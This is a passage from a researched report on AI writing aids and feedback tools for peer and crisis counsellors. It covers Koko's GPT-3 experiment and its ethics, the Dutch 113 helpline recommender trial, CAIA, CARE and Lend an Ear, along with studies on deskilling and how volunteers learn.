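The label also came too late to give recipients much choice. GPT-3 had to process a support seeker's post to draft a reply, so the model had already used what they had written by the time the notification arrived. Morris said that anyone who objected could leave the message unread, but that is a poor alternative for a person who has just asked for help, and Koko did not offer a reply written without AI instead.

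A more informative label might read, "A computer program wrote a first version of this reply. The person who sent it may not have changed it." Koko could have shown this before people posted and let them decline. In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, an interview study about supportive messages, one participant asked for similar clarity, saying "just be very clear like when it is or is not an AI". Plain wording could make some recipients trust the reply less, but that is a weak reason to be vague.

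### The case against Koko, and its reply

Informed consent means that people agree to take part in a study after learning what it involves and its risks. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee independent of the researchers, normally checks the plan first. Koko's test had neither informed consent nor IRB review. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called using AI without informing users "grossly unethical" and said such a test needed review before, during and after, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023). Leslie Wolf, who teaches research ethics at Georgia State University, worried that careless or biased text could make a person in pain feel worse if nobody reviewed it properly.

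The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable if the AI suggested something harmful, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the community members who chose to use it. The question was particularly awkward on Koko because the person approving a draft was an untrained stranger, often young, who might have come to the service for help a few minutes earlier. Such a person is poorly placed to recognise a dangerous draft, even if they can tell when one sounds odd.

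Morris defended the test by saying that everyone consents to the service when they join, that the test involved no deception and no added risk, and that Koko does not collect names, email addresses or phone numbers. He also said that Koko directs users at higher risk to crisis lines and had monitored the responses closely. In a public statement, Koko (2023) compared the drafts to the ready-made birthday greetings on social media, which users can adapt before sending.

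The argument about consent is the weakest of these. "Opt-in" described the supporter's choice to request a draft, and the support seeker had no equivalent choice. Agreeing to use a service is not consent to a test the person hasn't heard of. Anonymity protects privacy but doesn't help someone who receives a bad reply.

Koko's argument about risk is stronger, because unaided peers also write bad replies. A journalist who later asked the service about an uncommunicative partner got the reply "You should just dump him". GPT-3 would probably have drafted something gentler. But to know that the drafts added no risk, Morris would have had to compare harmful replies with and without them, and he reported no such comparison.

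Morris also called the test "just a product feature explored". Few people would want an ethics committee to approve every routine change to an online service, but this one affected what distressed people read when they asked for help. Morris himself had called it an experiment, compared two kinds of reply and announced a p-value.

### When US research rules apply

Koko probably broke no federal research rule. Congress required oversight of some research on people in 1974, after revelations that government researchers in the Tuskegee study had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The resulting rules apply to universities and other bodies that receive federal support for their research, and separate requirements apply to organisations seeking Food and Drug Administration approval for a medical product. Other private companies and non-profits generally have no federal duty to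 obtain informed consent or consult an IRB, and Morris said that Koko had received no federal funding. Edwards and Gizmodo had to correct early reports that research without informed consent was illegal.

Alex John London, who directs an ethics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that organisations the rules don't cover should seek review anyway, because it reduces risk. He also asked how Koko had kept people in acute crisis out of the test. Koko sends high-risk users elsewhere, which partly answers his question, but the experience of 7 Cups shows how easily such people get past filters.

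Besides saying that the rules did not apply, Morris said that a university could have run the same study as "exempt", a category for certain low-risk research. He did not say which exemption he meant. The federal exemption for harmless behavioural interventions covers only adults who agree in advance, and according to New Scientist, Koko's website said that most of its users were adolescents. Edwards reports that Morris also cited having no plan to publish the results, although he had just announced them to a very large audience.

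A university's involvement does not guarantee full review either. In August and September 2022, Koko ran a separate study that randomly gave young people at risk either a crisis hotline number or a short scripted exercise that included a safety plan. Researchers at Stony Brook University analysed the data, but the university's review office decided that their part was not human subjects research because Koko had recruited the participants and collected the data. The study did not test GPT-3 drafts, though *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) cites it as the source for the GPT-3 test.

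### Koko after the test

Koko said in January 2023 that its clinical advisory board would discuss guidelines for future work, including IRB approval. Grohol objected that the board should have considered this before the test. He also recalled that in 2017 Koko had released its bot on two Reddit forums without warning and angered users there. Morris told NBC News that Koko was looking for a way to have an outside IRB review product changes. It is unclear whether Koko ever set up such a review.

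Koko has since put more emphasis on short self-guided exercises. Closegap, a school wellbeing service that now offers some of them, counts more than nine peer-reviewed publications about Koko's platform, including three randomised trials on depression, anxiety and crisis support. Morris told Kantor (2025), in *We have to reach young people where they are*, that all of Koko's services were self-guided and that it was starting partnerships with language models and companion chatbots so that their struggling users could find help elsewhere. He was wary of young people relying entirely on language models not designed for mental health support.

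Koko still uses some AI. Morris's Stanford Law School biography, *Robert Morris*, describes "free AI-based digital interventions" and lists OpenAI among the platforms he has worked with. *Opening a door to mental-health help online* (Shay, 2026) reports that young people can still exchange short anonymous notes through WhatsApp, Discord or Telegram, and that Koko now takes advice from an external ethics board. It is not clear whether the board must approve a test before it reaches support seekers.

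## The Dutch suicide helpline trial: examples from past chats

113 Suicide Prevention, the national suicide helpline of the Netherlands, has tested a writing aid in live chats with people who were thinking about suicide. Unlike Koko, it got approval from a medical research ethics committee and randomly assigned counsellors to the tool. The tool searches old chats for similar moments and shows the counsellor what a colleague wrote, without composing any text itself. In *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2025) found that counsellors with the tool felt no better able to handle difficult situations. They also usually opened it when it could do little to help them.

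Before Salim Salmi developed the tool for his doctorate, he asked helpline staff whether they would prefer tailored AI advice of unknown origin or a less specific suggestion from a real conversation. Most chose the real conversation, according to *How AI can improve 113 Suicide Prevention's counselling services*, an article by CWI, the research institute where he worked.

### A prototype for writer's block

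Counsellors at 113, the Dutch suicide helpline, find that they take longer to reply as a chat gets harder and sometimes cannot think of anything to write. A senior colleague can read along and advise, but may be busy. In *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*, Salmi (2021) tested whether old chats could help counsellors in these situations.

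This first version cut 17,773 chats into nearly 1.3 million overlapping runs of five messages. It turned each run into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, by averaging the vectors of its words and giving common words less weight. Averaging ignores word order, so "He left me because I drink" and "I drink because he left me" would get the same vector.

Twenty-four interns, volunteers and trainees each answered three simulated chats, with two minutes for each reply. In one chat they could consult the ten closest matches from past chats, in another they had written advice from a senior counsellor, and in the third they had no help. They rated the help from −3 (hindering) to 3 (useful). The senior counsellor's advice averaged 1.46, while the past chats and no help both averaged −0.21. Opinions of the past chats varied widely, so some participants found them useful. According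 to CWI's article, counsellors chose the expert first and the tool second, but these ratings don't show a preference for the tool over no help.

Poor matches were part of the problem. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the passages dealt with the same issue as the current chat. Matched passages averaged 3.42, better than the 2.35 for random passages but still below the middle of the scale. Participants also seem to have wanted something they could use immediately, since most of those given the senior counsellor's advice copied it almost word for word.

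### How the trial version finds a match

For the trial, the researchers replaced the averaged word vectors with a transformer, a type of neural network that accounts for how the words in a text relate to each other. They trained it on the helpline's chats so that messages with similar meanings would get similar vectors even if they shared few words.

The tool compares two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

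cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Real vectors of this kind have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example:

| Message | Vector | Similarity to the new message |
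|---|---|---|
| New: "I can't tell my parents. They'd only worry." | (2, 1, 2) | |
| Old: "My sister has enough problems without hearing this." | (1, 2, 2) | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Old: "How long is the wait for a psychologist?" | (2, −2, 1) | 4/9 = 0.44 |

Each vector has length 3, so the first comparison is (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (3×3) = 8/9. The tool would rank the message about the sister higher and show what the counsellor in that chat wrote next.

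The formula doesn't measure whether that reply was any good, so the researchers addressed quality by filling the database with chats that support seekers had rated positively. It held 3,816 chats, with 187,000 messages and 91,252 possible suggestions. This filter is rough because a rating covers the whole chat, so a clumsy reply gets in if the rest of the conversation went well. Before adding the chats, they replaced user names and ran software to remove places and the names of other people.

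The tool runs in the counsellor's browser and shows examples only when the counsellor asks. It gives the five closest matches from past chats, one at a time, each with the colleague's reply and the three messages before it. This context lets the counsellor judge whether the situations are alike, but going through all five matches means reading about twenty messages.

The researchers disabled copy and paste so that counsellors would put suggestions in their own words. Another finding, from Salmi's thesis *From Words to Actions*, supports this caution about stock text. Counsellors' use of macros (ready-made texts) was associated with worse scores among support seekers. But counsellors may use macros when a chat is already going badly, so the macros may not be the cause.

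### Who took part

The researchers had calculated that they needed 74 counsellors, each rating up to ten shifts. In the first month 40 signed up, but 25 of them never completed a questionnaire. The researchers then recruited another 33 over two more weeks, at the meetings where counsellors start their shifts. The final groups had 27 counsellors with the tool and 21 without.

Salmi and colleagues did not report how many of the 48 participants were volunteers and how many were paid, so the results cannot show whether volunteers benefit more or less than paid staff. The helpline's leaflet describes its helpers as professionals and volunteers with intensive training (113 Suicide Prevention, 2025). Both groups had much more preparation than a new listener on 7 Cups, and a floor manager was on hand to help them.

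The trial measured self-efficacy by asking counsellors at the end of each shift to rate their agreement with the statement "I was able to handle difficult situations during this shift" from 1 to 10. The two groups completed 167 questionnaires, less than a quarter of the 740 the plan allowed for. Counsellors with the tool completed an average of 2.7 each, and those without it 4.4. If some counsellors skipped the form after very good or bad shifts, the average ratings could have been too high or too low.

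In the abstract, Salmi and colleagues wrote that the counsellors rated 188 shifts, but in the body of the paper 188 is the number of times counsellors used the tool. They also described 64 well-timed requests for suggestions as 64 "conversations" in the abstract. One chat can contain several requests, so the number of conversations is probably lower. This report uses the figures from the body because they are more consistent with each other.

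### No gain in confidence or speed

Self-efficacy averaged 7.54 with the tool and 7.9 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

Counsellors took an average of 43.8 seconds to respond in chats where they used the tool and 47.3 seconds in other chats. Salmi and colleagues call this "marginally lower" in the abstract, but the difference was not significant either (p = 0.32). They infer that the tool caused no delay. The averages are weak evidence for that, because one slow reply while a counsellor reads five old passages would hardly change the average for an hour-long chat.

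Chats with the tool lasted significantly longer, 66.2 minutes against 52.2. Both CWI and VU Amsterdam's *AI tool can help improve quality of 113 counselling* (2024) reported that they were slightly shorter, but may have confused chat length with response time.

Salmi and colleagues suggest that counsellors turned to the tool in complex conversations, perhaps to relieve mental fatigue. This is plausible, but counsellors also have more time to open the tool in a long chat. Suppose half of all chats last 30 minutes and half last 90, and counsellors open the tool at random moments, regardless of how hard the chat is and seldom more than once in a chat. Three quarters of the chats with the tool would then be long ones, so chats with the tool would average 75 minutes, compared with 60 for all chats.

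### Right suggestions, wrong moments

The usage records are more informative than the self-efficacy scores. Salmi and co-author Nikki van Eijk compared the suggestions for every request with what the counsellor wrote.

| Requests for suggestions | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 188 |
| With usable data | 180 |
| Not at the very start or end of a chat | 152 |
| At a suitable moment | 64 |
| At a suitable moment, with something useful among the five suggestions | 53 |
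| The same, and the counsellor used it in whole or in part | 36 |

Most of the losses came from bad timing. In many cases the counsellor had replied before opening the tool. In others the support seeker was still writing, or the counsellor asked again although the chat had not changed. The researchers take the late requests as a sign that counsellors were testing the tool or did not yet trust it. Some may have wanted to compare their own answer with a colleague's, which could help them learn but would not help the person who had already received the answer.

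The tool produced something useful in 53 of the 64 cases (83%) where the timing was right. In those 53 cases, counsellors copied a suggestion 15 times, evidently by retyping it, used elements of one 21 times and wrote something different 17 times. The tool produced something useful for only 50 of the 88 badly timed requests (57%) in the middle of a chat. One likely reason is that once the counsellor has replied, the tool is searching for a match to a conversation that has already moved on.

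The 83% still comes from a lenient test. A set of five suggestions passed if at least one was good, and one of the two people who judged them had built the tool. If each suggestion had the same independent chance of being useful, a 30% chance would produce that result. Someone in danger might then have to wait while the counsellor reads several poor matches to find a good one.

The figure of 36 may also overstate the tool's influence, because the coding could count a coincidental match as use. The researchers recorded that the counsellor had copied or partly used a suggestion in 23 of the 88 badly timed requests. Some counsellors may have worked the suggestion into a later message, but helpline replies often follow familiar patterns, so a suggestion could also match what a counsellor would have written anyway.

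The tool found the best matches for short messages and common situations, such as a support seeker not wanting to tell family or friends about their suicidal thoughts. Long, personal accounts were harder to match and tended to return equally long passages. Retrieval is therefore weakest where an experienced counsellor is most likely to want help. Salmi and colleagues suggest using the tool for new counsellors instead, since even common situations are unfamiliar to them, and introducing it during their training.

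### What the null result leaves open

The trial makes a large gain in self-efficacy unlikely. If the researchers' statistical model gave an estimate close to the raw difference of 0.36 points, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 points worse with the tool to 0.4 points better. The tool could still raise self-efficacy slightly, or lower it enough to matter. With 74 counsellors, the interval would have been narrower.

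This result measures the effect of having access to the tool, which counsellors were free to ignore. The group with access made 64 well-timed requests and completed 74 questionnaires, so counsellors used the tool properly less than once per rated shift on average. Even an excellent suggestion would be unlikely to change how someone felt about a whole shift of difficult chats. The comparison is still the right one for a helpline deciding whether to install this version, because a tool that people seldom use well brings little benefit. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if counsellors learned when to open the tool.

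Self-efficacy was also a questionable main outcome. Scores were already close to 8 out of 10, which left limited room for improvement. A counsellor could handle a chat better with the tool but feel no more capable, or could become more self-critical after seeing how well colleagues had replied.

More importantly, the trial did not report whether support seekers fared better. Salmi told VU Amsterdam that the helpline asks people to fill in a questionnaire before and after a chat, covering characteristics that may indicate suicidal behaviour. Comparing those answers between the two groups would have been more relevant than asking counsellors how the shift went, even if the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

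The researchers also did not report a check for harmful suggestions. They argue that showing only text written by people, in its original context, addresses the concern that AI may give dangerous instructions. This does prevent the program from inventing advice, but "Could you go to your father's tonight?" may be a good question for one person and a dangerous one for someone whose father is violent. The counsellor has to notice the difference, and the researchers recorded only whether suggestions were useful and whether counsellors used them.

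### From old chats to new text

Counsellors often opened the tool just after a colleague had passed them a chat from triage, the first assessment of a support seeker. They may have been testing it, but they also have to read the triage conversation at that point, and Salmi and colleagues concluded that a summary might be more useful then than an example. They also proposed trying a language model that writes its own suggestions, which might work better for long and unusual accounts. With such a model, the staff who preferred real conversations would lose the assurance that a colleague had written the words.

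Rising demand gives the helpline a practical reason to keep trying. 113 Zelfmoordpreventie's *Jaarverslag 2025* reports 236,000 helpline conversations in 2025, 27% more than the year before, and links part of the increase to referrals from ChatGPT and other AI applications. The helpline was developing AI to support and train its staff, and planned to continue in 2026. It is unclear whether the new tools retrieve old chats or generate text. Salmi told CWI that he wanted to build a "ChatGPT-like" model for tailored advice, with a person always between the AI and the support seeker.

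### CAIA: summaries and ideas for professionals

A German system called CAIA already generates summaries and advice for counsellors, though it does not draft their replies. Its panels appear beside the email correspondence. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week test with 34 professional counsellors, 11 of whom had recently qualified in online counselling. Thirteen trained students played the people seeking help, using realistic case descriptions, and exchanged 321 messages with the counsellors.

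CAIA also uses retrieval, but differently from the Dutch tool. For six of its seven functions, it looks up passages in counselling literature and gives them to a language model, which writes new text about the case. The table shows how often counsellors opened each function and how many positive and negative comments they left. The research team could track clicks for only 31 of the 34 counsellors, and some counts are calculated from percentages.

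| Function | What it provides | Times opened | Comments (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological Suggestions | Ideas for the next step, such as a question or a task | 190 | 8 / 5 |
| Hypotheses | Possible explanations of relationships and patterns | 178 | 3 / 7 |
| Counselling History | A summary of each message | 169 | 5 / 1 |
| Counselling Brief | What the person wants from counselling | 148 | 5 / 4 |
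| Current Situation Overview | Facts about home, work, family and health | 143 | 3 / 2 |
| Social Network Graph | A diagram of the people in the person's life | 132 | 1 / 14 |
| Generated Subject Line | A descriptive title for the first message | Always visible | None |

Counsellors opened the method suggestions and hypotheses most, but not by much. Some of those clicks were part of the evaluation, because the researchers had asked for comments in a notes panel and counsellors moved between that panel and the method suggestions 42 times. What counsellors had open while writing is stronger evidence. The method suggestions or hypotheses were open in about 26% of writing sessions, compared with 18% for the summaries, overviews and diagram combined. An open panel doesn't prove that anyone was reading it, but one counsellor commented that with the method suggestions they could "easily just start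 writing".

This fits the Dutch prototype study, where counsellors valued a senior colleague's advice far more than a set of old chats. In both cases, counsellors seem to have wanted a direction for their next message, but at 113 they had to work one out from someone else's conversation.

Generated text introduced errors that retrieval avoids. Counsellors complained that CAIA "entered information with no basis in the message content" and left out important facts. The diagram of social relationships gave people the wrong roles and showed some institutions twice, and counsellors opened it less as cases went on. Counsellors can usually recognise a badly matched old chat because it is about someone else, but an invented detail in a summary looks like any other fact about the case. CAIA reduces this risk by linking many of its points to their source passages, so that counsellors can check them.

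Counsellors who answer emails have time to do that, but those at 113 replied in well under a minute on average. CAIA's users were also professionals, and some noticed that its suggestions were inappropriate or conflicted with professional standards. A volunteer with an hour of training might have followed them. Steigerwald and colleagues measured whether counsellors accepted the system but did not test whether it improved the counselling.

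## CARE and practice with feedback for 7 Cups listeners

Salmi and colleagues concluded that their Dutch tool might suit new counsellors in training better than experienced ones. Hsu and colleagues designed CARE for training from the start. It suggests replies to 7 Cups volunteers while they practise with someone who is pretending to need help. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist now at Stanford University, worked on CARE and on three later studies in which the AI comments on what trainees write instead of writing for them. In two of these studies, trainees also wrote without help afterwards.

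### How CARE chooses its suggestions

CARE works with eight skills that are common on 7 Cups and consistent with motivational interviewing. They include open questions, reflections, affirmations and persuasion with permission. Once a chat has reached five messages, the program goes through four steps for each reply:

1. Eight classifiers, one per skill, take in the last five messages. Each estimates how likely it is that its skill suits the next reply.
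2. DialoGPT, a conversational relative of GPT-2, writes one reply for each of the three likeliest skills.
3. A filter removes replies that are abusive, swear excessively or ask for unnecessary personal details.
4. A panel above the text box shows the remaining replies, each under the name of its skill. Clicking on one copies it into the text box, where the volunteer can change it before sending.

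Suppose a support seeker writes, "He moved away for college and now he barely answers me." The panel might offer "What were things like before he left?" as an open question and "It sounds like you're scared of losing him" as a reflection. (These examples are invented.)

CARE learned which skill to use at which moment from highly rated chats rather than from experts. Hsu and colleagues took all the 7 Cups chats from January 2021 that support seekers had given five stars, more than 20 million messages in total, and assumed that whatever the volunteers did in them was appropriate. CARE therefore learned what well-liked volunteers usually do, which may differ from what a supervisor would recommend. The Dutch researchers' use of ratings to fill their database has the same weakness.

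The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 61% for closed questions to 87% for greetings, and was 65% for reflections. Some of the errors may be harmless, since more than one skill can suit the same moment. According to an automatic check, DialoGPT succeeded in 93% of its attempts to write an open question but only 64% of its attempts to write a reflection. CARE was therefore less reliable at showing understanding than at some other skills, and volunteers also find understanding hard to put into words.

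### Fifteen volunteers try it

Hsu and colleagues confined CARE to simulated chats mainly because a bad suggestion there cannot hurt anyone in distress. They also expected real conversations to be less predictable than their scripts, and thought live use would raise unresolved questions about privacy and who would audit the model. They worried that volunteers might come to rely on the tool and feel lost without it. They did not rule out live use in the long term.

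Fifteen American volunteers from 7 Cups took part in the user study. Each had two practice chats, one with CARE and one without, in random order. A researcher played the support seeker, using scripts adapted from real chats about anxiety or relationship stress.

Thirteen of the volunteers kept the CARE panel open throughout. Volunteers sent 199 replies when CARE was offering suggestions. They clicked on a suggestion before 75 of those replies (38%) and sent 45 of the 75 unchanged, so more than a fifth of the 199 replies were written entirely by CARE. When volunteers edited a suggestion, they usually kept nearly all of it and added something of their own.

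Replies written with CARE were also longer, at a median of 77 characters compared with 61. The study did not measure whether they were better.

Hsu and colleagues concluded that CARE especially helps novices in challenging situations, but this was based on participants' opinions rather than a measured gain. In a questionnaire, 13 of the 15 participants said that CARE helps more when the volunteer is new, and ten said the same about volunteers who feel stressed. Every participant had already completed at least 25 chats, and only four had been on 7 Cups for three months or less, so most were experienced volunteers judging what a beginner would need. Their opinion is useful because several of them coach new volunteers, but it can't show that novices gained most.

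Eight participants said CARE could disrupt their thinking, and some noticed made-up details, such as a guess at someone's gender. CARE used only the last five messages, so it could miss what the support seeker had said earlier. Two of the 15 participants thought its examples contained harmful messages occasionally or frequently, while the rest answered "rarely" or less.

### From writing replies to explaining mistakes

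In training, a supervisor usually lets the trainee answer first and then discusses the answer. Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues (2024) built a model to do something similar, described in *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors*. They designed the feedback with psychotherapy supervisors who each had more than 20 years' experience. The model first classifies a reply as appropriate or not. If it isn't, the feedback states what the counsellor should be trying to achieve at that point, lists the skills that need work and gives an alternative reply. It can also include praise for what went well.

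Two mental health professionals, starting from GPT-4 drafts, annotated 400 conversations in this way, and the researchers used them to train Llama 2, an open model. To check the model's feedback, they inserted its suggested reply into the conversation as if the counsellor had written it, then had the model assess that reply. If this second assessment identified a problem, the original feedback was probably poor, and further training steered the model away from such feedback. The aim was to improve the worst feedback, even if the average hardly changed, because a novice may not recognise bad advice.

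### Practice alone, or practice with feedback

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) combined this feedback model with simulated support seekers. Their system is also called CARE, but unlike the earlier CARE, it gives no help until the trainee has sent a reply.

The 94 participants were novices from the United States and Britain with an interest in psychology, social work or a related field and less than a year of counselling experience. After a five-minute tutorial, each had three chats with people played by GPT-4o:

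- a ten-minute chat with a man who was lonely after the holidays
- a 20-minute practice chat with a veteran who wanted to see his children again
- a final ten-minute chat with a young woman who had low self-esteem and whose parents favoured her sibling.

A random half of the participants could read AI feedback on their replies during the practice chat, and the others practised without it. Nobody had feedback in the first or last chat, so the last chat tested what participants could do unaided.

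Classifiers then labelled every reply. The table shows how the share of replies with each feature changed between the first chat and the last, in percentage points, with Cohen's d in brackets. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Feature of the reply | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52)* | +5.4 (0.23) | 15 (0.72)* |
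| Strong reflection | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32)* | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong question | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36)* | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Poor suggestion (fewer is better) | −5.9 (−0.39)* | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

The clearest result is for empathy, which fell in the group that practised without feedback and held steady or rose slightly in the group with feedback. Louie and colleagues also credit feedback with improving reflections and questions, because these rose significantly only in that group. The evidence for this is weaker, because the other group also improved a little and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

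Louie and colleagues suggest that practice without feedback made participants less empathic because they learned from how the simulated people reacted. GPT-4o, which played these people, had instructions to resist advice, and both groups gave bad advice less often by the end. But the simulated people responded the same way to empathic and cold replies, so participants who practised without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathic.

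The fall may also overstate any loss of skill. Everyone talked to the three simulated people in the same order, and the last was less open about her feelings, so participants asked more fact-finding questions and gave fewer empathic replies. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because both talked to her.

The feedback model and the scoring classifiers were also trained on the same annotated conversations, so participants who followed the feedback were learning the standard used to score them. The HAILEY study had a similar problem, but participants in this study wrote the final replies themselves, so a higher score does mean that they learned something.

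Participants' confidence was a poor measure of their skill. Those who practised without feedback became significantly more confident in skills such as reflecting feelings and asking open questions, although their empathy scores fell. The feedback group performed better, but its confidence in these skills did not rise significantly. This is another reason to be wary of self-efficacy as a measure, which was the Dutch trial's main outcome.

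Some participants also had problems with the feedback. One, who had received criticism on six of seven replies, felt that nothing would ever be right for the AI and worried about becoming a "generic text counselor". Others noticed that the feedback was contradictory or overlooked what the simulated person had already said. A participant with experience of addiction work objected that the model kept recommending empathy with the veteran when the safety of his children should have come first.

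### Lend an Ear

In the Lend an Ear experiment, Kumar and colleagues had people comfort a language model. The experiment had about ten times as many participants as Louie and colleagues' study, and they were ordinary Americans, not trainee counsellors. Each had three four-minute chats about problems such as a lost job or a parent's cancer diagnosis. Between chats, a randomly chosen quarter of participants received written feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. Another quarter watched two short videos by a communication expert, a third group had both, and a control group had neither.

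A language model rated each chat on three helpful habits (encouraging the person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding) and three unhelpful ones (giving unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing feelings). The overall score was the helpful ratings minus the unhelpful ones. The researchers also counted the participants who improved by more than measurement error could explain.

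| Group | Effect on overall score (standard deviations) | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

An effect of about one standard deviation is large for such a short lesson. But the videos, which lasted 92 seconds in total, had more than half that effect and reduced unsolicited advice by about as much as the coach did. A service with little money could start with the videos.

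The last column looks less impressive, since nearly four in five coached participants did not reliably improve. Many may have improved, but too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between one short chat and the next.

The coach and the automatic judge were both versions of GPT-4o working from the same list of habits, so Kumar and colleagues checked the scores with human raters. The raters chose the more empathic of two chats, and usually agreed with the judge when its scores for the two were far apart. From these comparisons, the researchers estimate that an observer would prefer a coached participant's later chat to their first about two thirds of the time. Their fitted curve gives a lower figure, about 58%, for the coach's average gain of 2.9 points. The improvement is probably real but harder for a reader to notice than the effect size suggests.

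Participants rarely copied the coach. In the coach-only group, only 1.3% of the next chats contained whole phrases it had recommended, although about a quarter contained a short fragment such as "it sounds like". Participants apparently learned a way of responding and chose most of the words themselves.

However, participants overrated their own performance. After 87% of chats, they said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the automatic judge's ratings agreed for only 9%.

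### When does a suggestion teach?

Volunteers can learn from a suggested reply by comparing it with what they were going to write. One participant in Hsu and colleagues' study said the suggestions helped at first, and that after a while they "kind of got the idea of how to be empathetic". But a suggestion can also save volunteers effort that would have been useful practice. Another participant said of the chat without CARE, "I have to work a little harder".

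Usage records do not show why a volunteer sent a suggestion unchanged. The volunteer may have had no idea what to say, or may have been about to type the same thing. One participant described saving time by sending suggestions that they would have typed anyway.

Feedback after the reply is safer in this respect because the trainee has to make an attempt first. Louie and colleagues chose this order, and they cite education research in which students did worse once they lost access to AI help. But neither their study nor Lend an Ear compared help before a reply with help after it, so beginners may learn just as much from seeing good examples first.

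Lost skill matters even if the tool is always available, because the volunteer is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. Someone who has never learned to tell a reflection from disguised advice is unlikely to notice when a draft confuses the two.

Researchers could test whether the tool improves or weakens volunteers' own skills by letting one group use it for a few weeks, then comparing how well that group and a group that never had it write without help. The comparison group is essential because volunteers' skills also change for other reasons.

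None of the live or near-live tools described so far, including HAILEY and the Dutch tool, has had this test. Seven volunteers in Hsu and colleagues' study happened to use CARE in their first chat and not in their second, but the researchers did not report whether the second chat benefited, and seven people would have been too few to tell. Louie and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues did test unaided writing, and found that feedback improved it. But their participants wrote within minutes of the lesson and might have forgotten it a month later. These studies don't show whether counsellors who use the Vandrevala copilot are right to worry about losing skill.

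### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

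Deskilling could explain this drop of six percentage points, but the study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The study covered 1,443 examinations, and the plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, came closer to the test described above. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI and after its removal. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was no better than the first. Experienced doctors' results barely changed across the phases.

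The AI seems to have made up for the less experienced doctors' weaker skills without improving or worsening those skills. The trial could have missed a moderate change in either direction, partly because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. It also had no group that never used AI. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results reassuring, so the Polish finding is far from settled.

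It is hard to say how much of this applies to counselling. The doctor still has to examine the whole bowel while the AI marks suspicious spots, but an AI that drafts replies can do nearly all of the volunteer's writing, which could make deskilling more likely. But a volunteer can also learn more from a good draft, by studying it and borrowing from it later, than a doctor can from a mark on a screen.

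### How volunteers change without a tool

Deskilling can only be judged against what volunteers would have learned on their own. *Adapting from Downturns* (Nguyen, Olson and colleagues, 2026) examined that learning in more than 1.5 million Crisis Text Line conversations from 2015 to 2020, before AI drafts reached live crisis chats. For each counsellor who had held at least 125 conversations, it compared the first 50 with the latest 50. The service assigns support seekers at random, so experienced counsellors did not get easier cases.

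A language model graded how each conversation ended, from 1 (for example, the person left abruptly) to 5 (the person seemed calmer and supported). Counsellors improved on average, but 36% did not improve. These figures cover only counsellors who reached 125 conversations, and fewer than a quarter get that far.

The grades are a narrow measure because they cover only the last six turns. Someone may also stop replying for reasons unrelated to the volunteer, such as a dead phone. Even so, the result means that services should not expect experience alone to improve their volunteers. It also means that a volunteer who makes no progress with a copilot has not necessarily been held back by it.

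Nguyen and colleagues then asked what distinguished the counsellors who improved. They trained a model to estimate, after each message, how likely the support seeker was to leave. In conversations that ended badly, they looked for the "downturn", the counsellor's reply that was followed by the largest rise in that risk. They then compared that reply with how the same counsellor handled similar moments later.

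One counsellor who improved first responded to a suicidal person by calling them brave and asking their name, and the person left. In a similar conversation later, the counsellor offered support and asked what had happened recently to make the person feel that way. Another counsellor, who did not improve, went from warm reassurance to blunter questions.

The researchers used such changes within the first 50 conversations to predict who would improve, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak for decisions about individual volunteers, and the test left out everyone whose progress was middling. A model that used only counsellors' messages at downturns was more accurate (60.3%) than one that used messages from all parts of their early conversations (56.9%).

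If volunteers learn most from situations they first handle badly, a tool that writes their replies in those situations could take away their best chance to learn. Some of Hsu and colleagues' participants said they would turn to CARE when they didn't know what to say. That may still be the right choice in a live crisis chat, where the safety of the person in danger matters more than the volunteer's learning. Simulated practice avoids this conflict because a trainee can get a reply wrong, find out why and try again without putting anyone at risk.

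## The Vandrevala copilot: AI drafts in live crisis chats

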